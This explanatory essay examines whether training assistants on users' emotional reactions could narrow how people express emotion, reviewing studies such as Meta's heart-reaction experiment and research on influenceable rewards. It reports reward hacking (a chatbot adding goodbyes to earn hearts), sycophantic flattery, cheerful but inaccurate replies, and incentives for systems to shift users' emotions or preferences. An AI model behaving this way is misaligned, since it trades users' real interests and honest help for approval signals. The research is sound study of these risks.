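# Whether AI assistants trained on users' emotional reactions could narrow how people express emotion

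## The question and the concepts it rests on

Some developers train AI assistants partly on signs of how users feel, called user affect signals. A signal may be a heart under a reply, a thumbs-up, an irritated tone of voice or the mood of the user's next message. The training makes assistants give more of the kinds of reply that pleased people. Whether it also changes how people express emotion is an open question. If an assistant responds better to some emotions than to others, users may come to express those emotions more and the rest less. With enough users, a whole population could come to put a narrower range of emotion into words.

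In a hypothetical case, a user tells an assistant about a bad day. The assistant replies kindly and briefly, wishes the user a wonderful evening and ends with a cheerful goodbye. The same thing happens the following week, and a few months later the user writes about bad days less often. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a real increase in goodbyes. When a Meta chatbot was trained partly on heart reactions, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version that gave hearts the most weight.

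The effect on the user is harder to establish. Someone who stops writing about bad days may be having fewer of them, may have found a friend to talk to, or may have decided that the assistant is only useful for practical tasks such as finding recipes. The assistant's replies may also have taught them to hold something back, but even then, the assistant's cheerfulness may have come from something other than training on users' emotional reactions.

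### Emotion felt and emotion expressed

Emotional expression is the emotion a person shows, whether in words, voice, face or symbols such as emojis. It often differs from what the person feels, but it is all that a text-based assistant receives. If a user's messages grow more cheerful over a year, the messages alone cannot show whether the user is happier or feels the same as before and has stopped mentioning unhappy feelings.

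Social norms bear on both. The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild introduced the term "feeling rule" in 1979 for a shared expectation about what a person should feel in a situation. A mourner at a funeral who notices mostly relief, because the illness was long, may feel guilty and try to summon grief; the guilt comes from a feeling rule. A display rule covers only what the person should show. A child who unwraps a dull jumper from a grandmother ought to smile, and nobody requires the child to like the jumper. (Where a paid job requires people to manage their feelings and display, Hochschild called the effort emotional labour.)

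According to *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana*, display rules train people to dampen, intensify, neutralise, qualify, mask or fabricate an emotional reaction, depending on the setting. A user who leaves out their disappointment at a useless answer is following a display rule, and so is one who warmly thanks the assistant for it.

People learn these rules young. *Yucatec Maya Children's Responding to Emotional Challenge* asked children whether it is better to show or hide each of five emotions. The younger children's answers did not differ from chance for any emotion, but the older children judged, well above chance, that happiness is better shown. Emotional expression can also depend on who is present. In an experiment by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, recounted in *Tears of Joy as an Emotional Expression of the Meaning of Life*,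 American and Japanese participants watched a film. When a stranger was present, the Japanese viewers tended to cover negative emotion with smiles, and the Americans did not.

Typed expression has rules of its own. *Are you really smiling?* extends the idea of display rules to emojis, and treats the appropriateness of a display as depending on who is displaying, to whom, in what setting, and which emotion. An assistant is a new kind of recipient. People might treat it with the manners they use with other people, or drop those manners because no person will be offended. There is some evidence for the second possibility. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants who preferred to share their emotions with an AI believed that it was much less judgmental than a human. For such users, display rules may be weak at first with an assistant, and training would have to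 create a pressure that was not already there.

### How feedback trains an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then adjust it with feedback in three steps.

1. **People score replies.** In the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators judge replies according to written guidelines. Developers can also use reactions from ordinary users. Either way, the result is a large set of conversations in which each judged reply carries a mark of how well it went down.
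2. **A reward model learns the scores.** This is a second model, which takes in a conversation and a reply and predicts the score. It is needed because users rate very few replies, whereas the reward model can put a number on any reply, including one that no person has ever seen.
3. **Developers adjust the assistant.** The assistant produces several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the developers change the assistant's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that high-scoring replies become more likely. They repeat this thousands of times, usually with a penalty that stops the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point.

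The reward model scores the assistant's replies, not the user, and no step instructs the assistant to prefer happy users, so any pressure on what users express would be a by-product. That pressure could still be predictable, because a reward model reproduces the preferences of the people who gave the scores. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that raters favour warmth, validation and agreement. They add that raters judge individual responses, so the scores don't account for the effect of a hundred such responses on one person.

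*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes training from two other ways an assistant's behaviour can change: adapting within the current conversation and retrieving stored information about the user. Training changes the model's parameters, which affects everyone who uses that version of the assistant, while the other two can affect a single user. The three are hard for users to tell apart because they see the conversation but may not see the stored profile or the objective behind it. Any of the three could have produced the cheerful goodbye in the bad-day case.

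### Four links in the chain

For the worry to be right, all of the following must hold:

1. User affect signals enter the training of assistants.
2. The trained assistant treats users differently depending on the emotion they express.
3. Users change what they express as a result.
4. Those changes run in the same direction across many people.

A chain like this is weaker than it looks when one considers the links singly. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 24%. (The 70% is only an illustration; nobody has estimated the real figures.)

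The evidence is strongest on whether signals of users' emotions are used in training. Meta has used hearts, and *WildReward* (2026) builds a reward model from users' next messages, grading a reply highly when the user responds with excitement, interest or approval. *EmoLLM* (2026) rewards a model for the predicted improvement in the user's emotional state from the start to the end of a conversation.

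The treatment gap is the difference in how an assistant handles two messages that make the same request but express different emotions. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that the emotional tone of companion chatbots rises and falls with that of their users, and that the chatbots react even more strongly to a burst of joy than to a burst of anger. This is suggestive, but a chatbot trained without affect signals might do the same, because people also mirror one another in the human conversations it learned from.

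The familiar criticism that chatbots flatter their users supports the narrowing worry less than one might expect. *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026) describes chat models that over-affirm whatever the user brings and withhold correction, and criticises this feedback for depending too little on what the user actually did. An assistant that was equally warm to everyone, in every mood, might well be bad for people, but it would have no treatment gap, so its behaviour would not teach users that sadness is received less well than joy.

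Most of the material on whether users adjust is theoretical. Ifländer and colleagues argue that people whose emotions a system keeps misreading through a stereotype may change what they allow themselves to feel, "or at least to express", in anticipation of its response. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a user and chatbot adapting to each other, so that both are different at the five-hundredth interaction than at the tenth. The chatbot offers possibilities, the user picks some and reinforces them, and "over time the field narrows". Both accounts are plausible, but neither measures how often this happens or how much users change.

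The same framework describes routines between one user and one chatbot, so evidence of these routines would not by itself show that users change in the same direction. One person might stop writing about sadness while another stops writing about pride, leaving the population as a whole much the same. When many millions of people use a single trained model, there is reason to expect it to push them in the same direction, although personalisation works against this.

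### What "narrower" could mean

Emotional range is how many kinds of emotion people express and how evenly they express them. Three changes could be called narrowing, and each can happen without the others.

**Each person expresses fewer emotions than they used to.** For example, someone who used to write about anger, pride, sadness and gratitude now writes almost entirely about gratitude.

**People become more alike.** Suppose that Ana expresses only anger and pride, in equal parts, and Ben only sadness and gratitude, also in equal parts. A year later, both express all four equally. Each has a wider range than before, but they no longer differ in the emotions they express. A researcher who pooled their messages would miss this change, because each emotion would make up a quarter of the total in both years. The reverse could also happen. If four people who each expressed all four emotions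 came to express only one each, and each a different one, their individual ranges would narrow while the differences between them grew.

**Expression tracks events less closely.** Over ten good days and ten bad ones, a user writes cheerfully on the good days and glumly on the bad. Over another ten good and ten bad days, the user writes cheerfully on five of each and glumly on the rest. Both periods have ten cheerful and ten glum messages, so the range of expression is the same, but in the second period a message's tone no longer indicates whether the day was good or bad.

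Existing claims about narrowing tend to concern only one of these. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, reports on an opinion paper in which computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California argue that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think. That claim is about people becoming more alike in their language and reasoning generally, not specifically in emotion. Kim (2026), in *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, proposes that chatbots narrow the range of emotion a person experiences by restating the user's words in tidier form before the user has finished searching for them. This effect would involve feeling as well as expression, and it does not depend on using affect signals in training. Kim acknowledges that no metric for the effect exists yet. The results so far on a related measure come from simulations, and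 a planned evaluation with 48 people had not taken place.

A shift towards positive emotion is separate from all three, though easy to confuse with them. Suppose that 30% of a person's emotional messages express sadness, 30% anger, 20% joy and 20% gratitude. Later the figures are 20% sadness, 20% anger, 30% joy and 30% gratitude. Positive messages have risen from 40% to 60%, but the number of emotions and the evenness of the mix are the same. If someone had expressed almost nothing but sadness at first, a move towards joy would widen their range. So even solid evidence that an assistant's users had become more cheerful would not show whether their emotional expression had narrowed.

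### The nearest existing studies

As of December 2026, no published study appears to test all four links together. The closest is an experiment in *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026). American workers with supervisory duties had ChatGPT draft a public statement and then improve it, while expressing praise, blame, anger or no emotion towards it. Raters who did not know the conditions scored the improvement on a five-point scale. Scores averaged 3.70 after praise and 3.53 after anger, against 2.84 after a neutral tone. The average after blame, 3.32, did not differ reliably from neutral. Participants then wrote an email, without AI help, to a subordinate who had forgotten a testing step. Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion in the email than those who had praised it (2.21 against 1.38).

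The experiment found a difference in treatment and some carry-over into messages meant for people. But the researchers told participants which emotion to express, so the study cannot show whether users would drift towards whatever works on their own. Everyone also used the same model, so the study did not test the effect of training. If users did learn from these results, they would find that a flat tone gets the least improvement and that anger does nearly as well as praise, which would give them a reason to show an assistant more emotion, including negative emotion.

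Other studies have looked at different outcomes. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* found that talking with an AI about emotional or personal experiences changed people's beliefs about its capacity for emotional support and made them more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. This finding concerns whom people share their emotions with rather than which emotions they share. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises a four-week study in which heavier users ended up lonelier, less sociable with other people and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Emotional range is not among the outcomes it describes. The gap may be partly due to a shortage of instruments. Ifländer and colleagues point out that the field still lacks evaluations that follow a user over many turns and can detect effects that build up slowly.

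## How users' feelings become a training reward

Signals of users' feelings fall into four main groups: deliberate reactions, praise or complaints in the next message, continued use of the assistant, and tone of voice or facial expression.

Companies have trained deployed products on reactions that users give deliberately. Meta has used hearts, and OpenAI has used thumbs ratings. These reactions are easy to interpret, but few people leave them. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3% and notes that those who do often have extreme opinions.

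Writing the next message takes the user no extra effort. Research on these messages mostly uses two public collections of chat logs. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where visitors compare anonymous models. Studies of these logs show what developers could do with such messages, which may differ from what companies do with their own users' messages.

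Continued use (retention) is a weaker sign of feeling, since people return to tools they need as well as to tools they like. Meta used it to choose between other signals. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have given more hearts. Meta did not include retention in the reward. Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to model, though they list retention among the signals worth exploring.

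*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a research prototype that uses a webcam to read the user's facial expressions and adjust an answer while the model is still writing it. The software estimates seven emotions from the face and converts them into four states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. Between sentences, a controller can switch the model to a version that simplifies, summarises, gives an example or an analogy, or acknowledges frustration. Twenty participants reported larger learning gains with Aura than with an unadapted Llama 3 model, and their interactions with Aura were 21% shorter than with the comparison systems. The controller's reward is positive for engagement and negative for the other three states. But Schuchert and Holz trained the controller on 24,929 artificial sessions written by GPT-4o, so the participants' expressions changed the answers they were reading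 but did not train the system.

### Hearts and thumbs in deployed assistants

Meta's experiment used heart reactions from users to train its assistant. In the Meta AI chatbot, users can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. About one reply in a thousand gets one. Hearts are more common in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

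Han and colleagues first collected a million examples from the chatbot's ordinary traffic. Each example held up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it did not. An unaltered sample would have contained only about a thousand hearts, so they raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, or 100,000. Because every reply without a heart is labeled 0, a reply that comforted someone who then put the phone down counts the same as one that annoyed them.

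They used these examples to train a classifier, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Its output, P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it ranked the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. It also predicted well how users as a group would respond to a new model. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. However, the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because people rarely react warmly to a refusal.

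In the last step, Han and colleagues used P[Love] to train a larger Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model produced four replies, and training moved it towards the best one. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. The team then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

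| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The helpfulness scores, which come from the helpfulness reward model rather than from users, fell by about 5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues considered the moderate version the better balance.

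The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Both versions trained on hearts also ended with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one example, a user said that their day was going badly. The baseline chatbot offered sympathy and ended by asking what was on their mind. The reply with the higher P[Love] score also offered sympathy and invited the user to talk, but it ended with reassurance and a list of resources.

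The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a reward to score higher without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, likely because people give hearts at the end of conversations that went well. Adding a goodbye can therefore raise the score without making the conversation go any better. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.

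The evidence for an increase in hearts is weaker for the moderate version than for the aggressive one. Meta randomised users, but the analysis treated every prompt as an independent observation. One affectionate user can send fifty prompts and give hearts to many of the replies, so a million prompts provide less information than they would if each came from a different person. Accounting for this would probably increase the standard errors. The moderate version's result had a p-value of 0.034, so a standard error only 8% larger would make it statistically insignificant at the usual 5% level. The aggressive version's result would remain significant with a standard error almost three times as large. Even without correction, the 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from an increase of less than 1% to one of nearly 19%.

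Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. People are likely to express a lot of emotion in these conversations, but the test measured reactions to the chatbot's messages, not changes in the users' own messages.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

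A 2026 Anthropic study of conversations with its assistant Claude gives another reason to be cautious about using approval as a training target. Users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them, for instance by encouraging a distorted view of reality. Both cases concern what users approve of, and neither shows that an assistant treated cheerful users better than sad ones.

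### Rewarding the user's emotion itself

A user who gives a reply a heart is judging that reply. Some researchers instead reward an assistant for the emotion the user shows afterwards, or the emotion a model predicts the user will feel. In 2019, before today's chatbots, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained dialogue models on several signals from human conversations, including the sentiment of what people wrote back.

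Several recent systems train assistants with simulated users, which can supply as many practice conversations as developers want. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays people who each have a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the assistant, the simulator estimates how that person would feel about it, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the assistant's reward for the whole conversation is the final emotion score divided by 100.

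This training raised a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional support conversations. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. But the benchmark and the training use the same simulation framework, and by default the same language model plays the users in both, so the assistant may partly have learned what raises that simulator's scores. Wang and colleagues point out that the framework's scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships, which is some evidence that the scores reflect more than the simulator's quirks.

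The training prompt gave the assistant the goal of improving a friend's mood or becoming closer to them. Versions that had to write out their reasoning first were better at finding replies suited to the situation, while those that replied directly tended to settle on safe, generic phrases such as "I'm here for you".

*EmoLLM*, by contrast, rewards predicted improvement in mood instead of the final level. On a five-point scale, the assistant would get 2 points if a user went from 2 to 4, and none if the user started and ended at 5. RLVER's rule would give the second conversation the higher reward.

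*EmoLLM* combines its emotional reward with several others. A judge model also scores each reply for factual consistency, the quality of the assistant's reasoning and the plausibility of the user's predicted reaction, and deducts points for needless reasoning. This mix seems to have protected accuracy. On medical conversations, the first stage of training cut factual accuracy from 87.5% to 76.1%, but accuracy rose to 91.9% after reinforcement learning with the full set of rewards. GPT-5 mini both played the users and judged the replies during training, so the emotional improvement is its prediction about users it simulated.

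An emotional reward used alone can have a different effect. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, tested one in LUSTER, a system that helps people with tasks such as finding a suitable place and booking it. LUSTER produces several possible replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive emotion counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward for a reply is its value minus the average value of the replies, divided by their standard deviation:

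reward = (value of this reply − average value) / standard deviation

Suppose four replies to an annoyed customer produce values of 1, 0, 0 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the first reply gets a reward of about 1.4, the last gets about −1.4 and the other two get 0. If all four replies leave the customer equally annoyed, LUSTER discards the example, because no reply did better than another. LUSTER compares only replies to the same person at the same moment, so a reply does not automatically get a higher reward because the customer was cheerful from the start.

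With Llama 3.2 3B as the underlying model, the sentiment reward raised the average sentiment of simulated users from 0.342 to 0.404, on a scale from −1 to 1. It also reduced task completion from 54.7% to 49.0%, and more replies left out or invented details. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model could produce positive sentiment even when its information was incomplete or wrong. When they rewarded task success as well, sentiment was 0.352 and task completion rose to 58.0%.

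With Phi-3.5-mini, however, the same sentiment reward increased task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%, although errors of detail also increased. Training on users' emotions does not always make an assistant worse at its job, but a developer who measured only sentiment would have missed the failure in the Llama version.

Feng and colleagues also had paid participants use the full LUSTER system and a simpler version without the emotional components or reinforcement learning. Warm closings appeared in 22.2% of conversations with the full system, against 10.2% with the simpler one. Meta's chatbot also became more inclined to end conversations warmly, but it asked fewer follow-up questions. The full LUSTER system asked for clarification more often than the simpler version, in 72.7% of conversations against 53.1%, possibly because its reward included completing the task, which often requires asking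 for a missing detail. The two versions differed in several ways, so the sentiment reward may not have caused either difference.

### Learning from praise and complaints

A real user's next message often contains a clue to their mood, even though they don't score it from 0 to 100 after each reply. *ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) turns the sentiment of that message directly into a reward. A small classifier estimates the probabilities that the message is positive, neutral or negative, and the score is the positive probability minus the negative one. If a message is 70% likely to be positive, 20% neutral and 10% negative, the previous reply scores 0.6. Zhang then trains the reward model on these scores.

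The classifier was right 70–76% of the time on several standard collections of emotional text. These collections label emotion in general, but the method depends on detecting whether someone was satisfied with a reply, which can differ from the emotion in their message. A user who has just received good help with a eulogy might write about how much they miss their father. A classifier that reads only this message could easily mark it as negative and penalise the help. This error is more troubling than random noise when considering whether training narrows emotional expression, because it would count against replies that led people to talk about sadness.

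Other methods rely more on what the user asks for than on the mood of the message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to help sort the user messages in WildChat. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% tried a request again with some feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?" The researchers had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory reply using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original.

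A second version of reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) builds a written profile of each user from past conversations. The model produces 64 possible replies to a request, and a reward model scores them using that profile. The system can learn that one person likes short answers and another likes long ones, so it doesn't have to push everyone towards the same style.

The profiles also suggest that Meta's hearts are a poor guide to the tone people generally want. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred serious, formal and professional replies, and 4.9% casual, friendly and humorous ones. WildChat users may differ from Meta AI users, and a language model inferred the preferences from their conversations. But hearts are rare and cluster in personal conversations, so a reward based on them could easily make an assistant more bubbly than most of its users want.

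Jin and colleagues argue that people will be more likely to give written feedback if they know a model will learn from it. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it would mean more complaints and corrections, whereas we would expect fewer if the training narrowed how people express emotion.

DRIFT trains a model using only users' dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues used labels that GPT-4 had assigned to 88,920 WildChat conversations, of which about 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. Each reply that a user was unhappy with became a bad example. To produce the matching good example, they showed the current model the whole conversation, including the complaint, and asked it for a better answer. They repeated the process as the model changed, so the good examples could improve with it. On WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, this raised the score of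 a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.66 to 51.69, so learning from users evidently doesn't require praise. A comparison method that used replies users had liked as its good examples lowered the score to 37.86 after two rounds.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback made up more than half of the messages in later turns, and most of it was negative. When GPT-4o mini sorted the same messages into praise, complaint and neither, it matched the human label only 55% of the time.

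Another problem with praise was that, in both chat collections, the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise a model for answering inadequate requests that it might have refused. Some LMSYS users praised replies to encourage the model to carry out harmful tasks. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average, perhaps because users were acknowledging good answers to demanding questions. Praise can therefore reward quite different behaviour, depending on who uses the service and what for.

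Liu and colleagues trained on complaints by having a stronger model write replies that addressed them. The content of the complaints helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on WildBench. Jin and colleagues also found their data noisy. Their rewriting method gained 23.4 points with a quality filter in an evaluation based on individual users' preferences, but only 2.5 points without it. The filter relied on reward models, so much of the benefit depended on a separate judgement of which feedback to trust.

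Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that earlier work blamed user feedback when the fault was in the evaluation. They planted errors in good replies, such as changing a command that deletes inactive user accounts so that it deleted every account. They then asked other models to improve the replies, with or without feedback from a simulated user. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback, compared with 42.7% without it. When the problems came from complaints in real conversations, the same model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it.

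They then looked at the real complaints that only the version written with feedback had resolved. A language model acting as judge, which could also declare a tie, preferred that version just 54% of the time when the small model had written the replies and 34% of the time when a larger model had. If judges often miss the improvement, studies that rely on them will underestimate the value of feedback.

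The evidence is firmer for the planted errors than for the real complaints, because the automatic check of whether a problem had been solved agreed closely with human annotators on the planted errors but only weakly on real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of single replies, not assistants trained on the feedback. Before they began, they removed all positive feedback, and also the complaints that reflected only one user's taste. Their results support using complaints to find and correct mistakes, but they do not show whether praise is a reliable reward.

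## Why such a reward can favour some user emotions

Training on hearts does not necessarily favour happy users, even though they may well give more hearts than sad users however the assistant replies. Meta's training compared replies to the same message, so the user's emotion was the same for every reply. Suppose a warm reply gets two more hearts per 1,000 than a curt one, and happy users give either reply five more per 1,000 than sad users do. The warm reply still leads by two with both groups, so the extra five hearts don't affect what the assistant learns.

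*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) tested three reward models on GPT-4o's answers to 127 questions. Each model scored the same answers under seven conditions that differed in how they described the user, and the description explained 7–30% of the variation in scores. One reward model gave its highest scores when the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, and another gave that user its lowest. The paper concludes that training inherits whichever bias the reward model has. But a bonus that applies to every reply to a distressed user cancels out, just as the five hearts do. The description would influence the assistant only if it changed which of several replies scored best, and the study could not test this because it scored only one answer to each question.

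The cancellation works only if the reward model separates the user's mood from the merits of the reply. Meta's reward model didn't do this with goodbyes, and gave them high scores because they came at the end of good conversations. As a result, a sad user can receive a reply that scored highly because other people were happy.

A bias between emotions therefore needs one of three routes:

1. **Different best replies.** The kind of reply that scores highest for a sad user differs from the kind that scores highest for a cheerful one.
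2. **Steering.** The assistant's reply changes the emotion the user shows later, and the training counts the later reward.
3. **Selection.** The company chooses between versions of the assistant using figures that depend on who keeps using it.

People often want different replies to different emotions, such as consolation after a funeral and congratulations after a graduation. This becomes a problem when the highest-scoring reply to an emotion gives the user less room to express it. In Meta's example of a user having a bad day, Han and colleagues attribute one reply's higher score partly to its lack of a follow-up question. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, describes a similar tendency in ordinary preference labels, which overemphasise immediate repair of the user's mood because raters compare replies within a single session. A cheerful user has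 no bad mood to repair, so this pressure would fall mainly on replies to unhappy users.

### Looking one turn ahead, or several

Steering depends on how far ahead the training looks. Let e be the emotion the user shows, a a possible reply, and R(e, a) the expected reward for giving that reply to a user showing that emotion. One-turn training looks for the reply with the highest immediate reward:

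best reply = the a that maximises R(e, a)

Many-turn training looks for a policy, written π, which is a rule for choosing replies throughout a conversation. The best policy maximises

E_π[ R(e₀, a₀) + R(e₁, a₁) + … + R(e_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) ]

The subscripts number the turns, starting from 0. H is the horizon, the number of turns included. E_π is the average over all the conversations the policy might produce. The user's next emotion depends partly on the reply, and P(e_{t+1} | e_t, a_t) is the probability of each possible emotion at turn t + 1, given the emotion and the reply at turn t. If H is 1, the two objectives are the same.

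Consider an invented example, with rewards in hearts per 1,000 replies. A sad user writes to an assistant, which can either ask about the sadness or reassure the user. Asking earns 1.0 now and reassuring earns 0.6. The user is cheerful on the next turn with probability 0.3 after asking and 0.6 after reassuring. A cheerful turn earns 3.0 and a sad one 0.5. One-turn training favours asking, by 1.0 to 0.6. Over two turns the totals are:

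asking: 1.0 + (0.3 × 3.0) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 2.25

reassuring: 0.6 + (0.6 × 3.0) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 2.6

Training on two turns favours reassuring. Cheerful users' generosity cancelled out when only one turn counted, but it now decides the result because the assistant can affect whether the user is cheerful. Reassuring loses 0.4 hearts immediately but gains 0.75 later on average, because it adds 0.3 to the probability of a turn worth 2.5 more hearts. The result reverses if the later gain falls below the immediate loss.

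| Version of the example | Asking | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | **1.0** | 0.6 |
| Two turns | 2.25 | **2.6** |
| Two turns, but a cheerful turn earns only 1.5 | **1.8** | 1.7 |
| Two turns, but reassuring cheers up only 40% of users | **2.25** | 2.1 |
| Two turns, but asking earns 1.5 at once | **2.75** | 2.6 |
| Two turns, but a quarter of users leave after reassurance and none after a question | **2.25** | 2.1 |

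The break-even points are a cheerful turn worth about 1.83, a 46% chance of cheerfulness after reassurance, an immediate reward of 1.35 for asking, and 17.5% of users leaving after reassurance. The last matters because Meta's models trained on heart reactions tended to close conversations. A user who has left gives no more hearts, so training over several turns might discourage the premature goodbyes that one-turn training produced.

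A third turn can reverse the result again. Suppose the comfort wears off but talking the problem through helps, so the user is cheerful on the third turn with probability 0.6 if the assistant first asked a question and 0.3 if it first reassured them. The third turn then adds 2.0 hearts to the total for asking and 1.25 to the total for reassuring, bringing them to 4.25 and 3.85.

The first number may be the least reliable. If users generally give more hearts to replies without a follow-up question, as in Meta's bad-day example, then reassuring earns more reward immediately, and steering isn't needed to explain why the assistant prefers to reassure.

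### Incentives to change the user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They replace e with θ, a person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person can value the same event differently under each θ, and an AI system's actions can change θ. In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one a system shows him earns a reward of −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns 100. If the system maximises the total of the rewards Bob gives at the time, converting him is the best policy at any horizon longer than two turns.

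They also prove a theorem for a simple case with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the best long-run average reward without the change is lower, by some fixed margin, than the average the system could get after it, then a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. The assumption of a one-way change fits a lasting habit, such as no longer mentioning sadness to the assistant, much better than a passing mood, since a cheerful user can be sad again tomorrow.

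According to Carroll and colleagues, a longer horizon gives a system time for more kinds of influence and more time to benefit from them, but it can also make the system account for long-term harms. Clickbait, for example, increases the reward when only the next click counts but reduces it once the system accounts for lost trust. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) gives an emotional example. The model trained with RLVER, which rewards a simulated user's final emotion score, endorsed a user's hostile view of a conflict. This validated the complaint but made the conflict worse, and the score fell to 10 out of 100. A model that explored the user's need for recognition reached 98. This single conversation was chosen to showcase the newer method, but it illustrates how agreeing with an upset user can fail to improve even the user's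 mood.

A system may also have an incentive but not act on it because it has too little data, training or capacity, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They distinguish removing an incentive, for instance by penalising influence heavily, from hiding it, for instance by training the system as though its outputs had no effect on the user.

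Hidden incentives can come back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they later receive, including by changing the people who supply it. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Defecting added half a point immediately but took away a full point on the next round. The researchers set the program to maximise only the present reward, so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

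They then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, many of the learners learned to cooperate. No individual learner was looking ahead, but those that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. Rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices, largely removed the effect.

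Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure such influence before a system reaches its users. They simulated users whose preferences shifted in response to recommendations, and trained a model on records of those users' choices to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They compared the predicted preferences with the users' initial ones and with those the users would have under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

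A recommender that optimised only for the next choice scored 5.71 for engagement, and one that optimised for the longer term scored 7.49. But when the researchers scored the same recommendations against users' original preferences, the results were 1.99 and −0.08. Both systems had shifted users' preferences, the longer-term one much more. Adding a penalty for unusual shifts raised the longer-term system's score on original preferences to 6.21.

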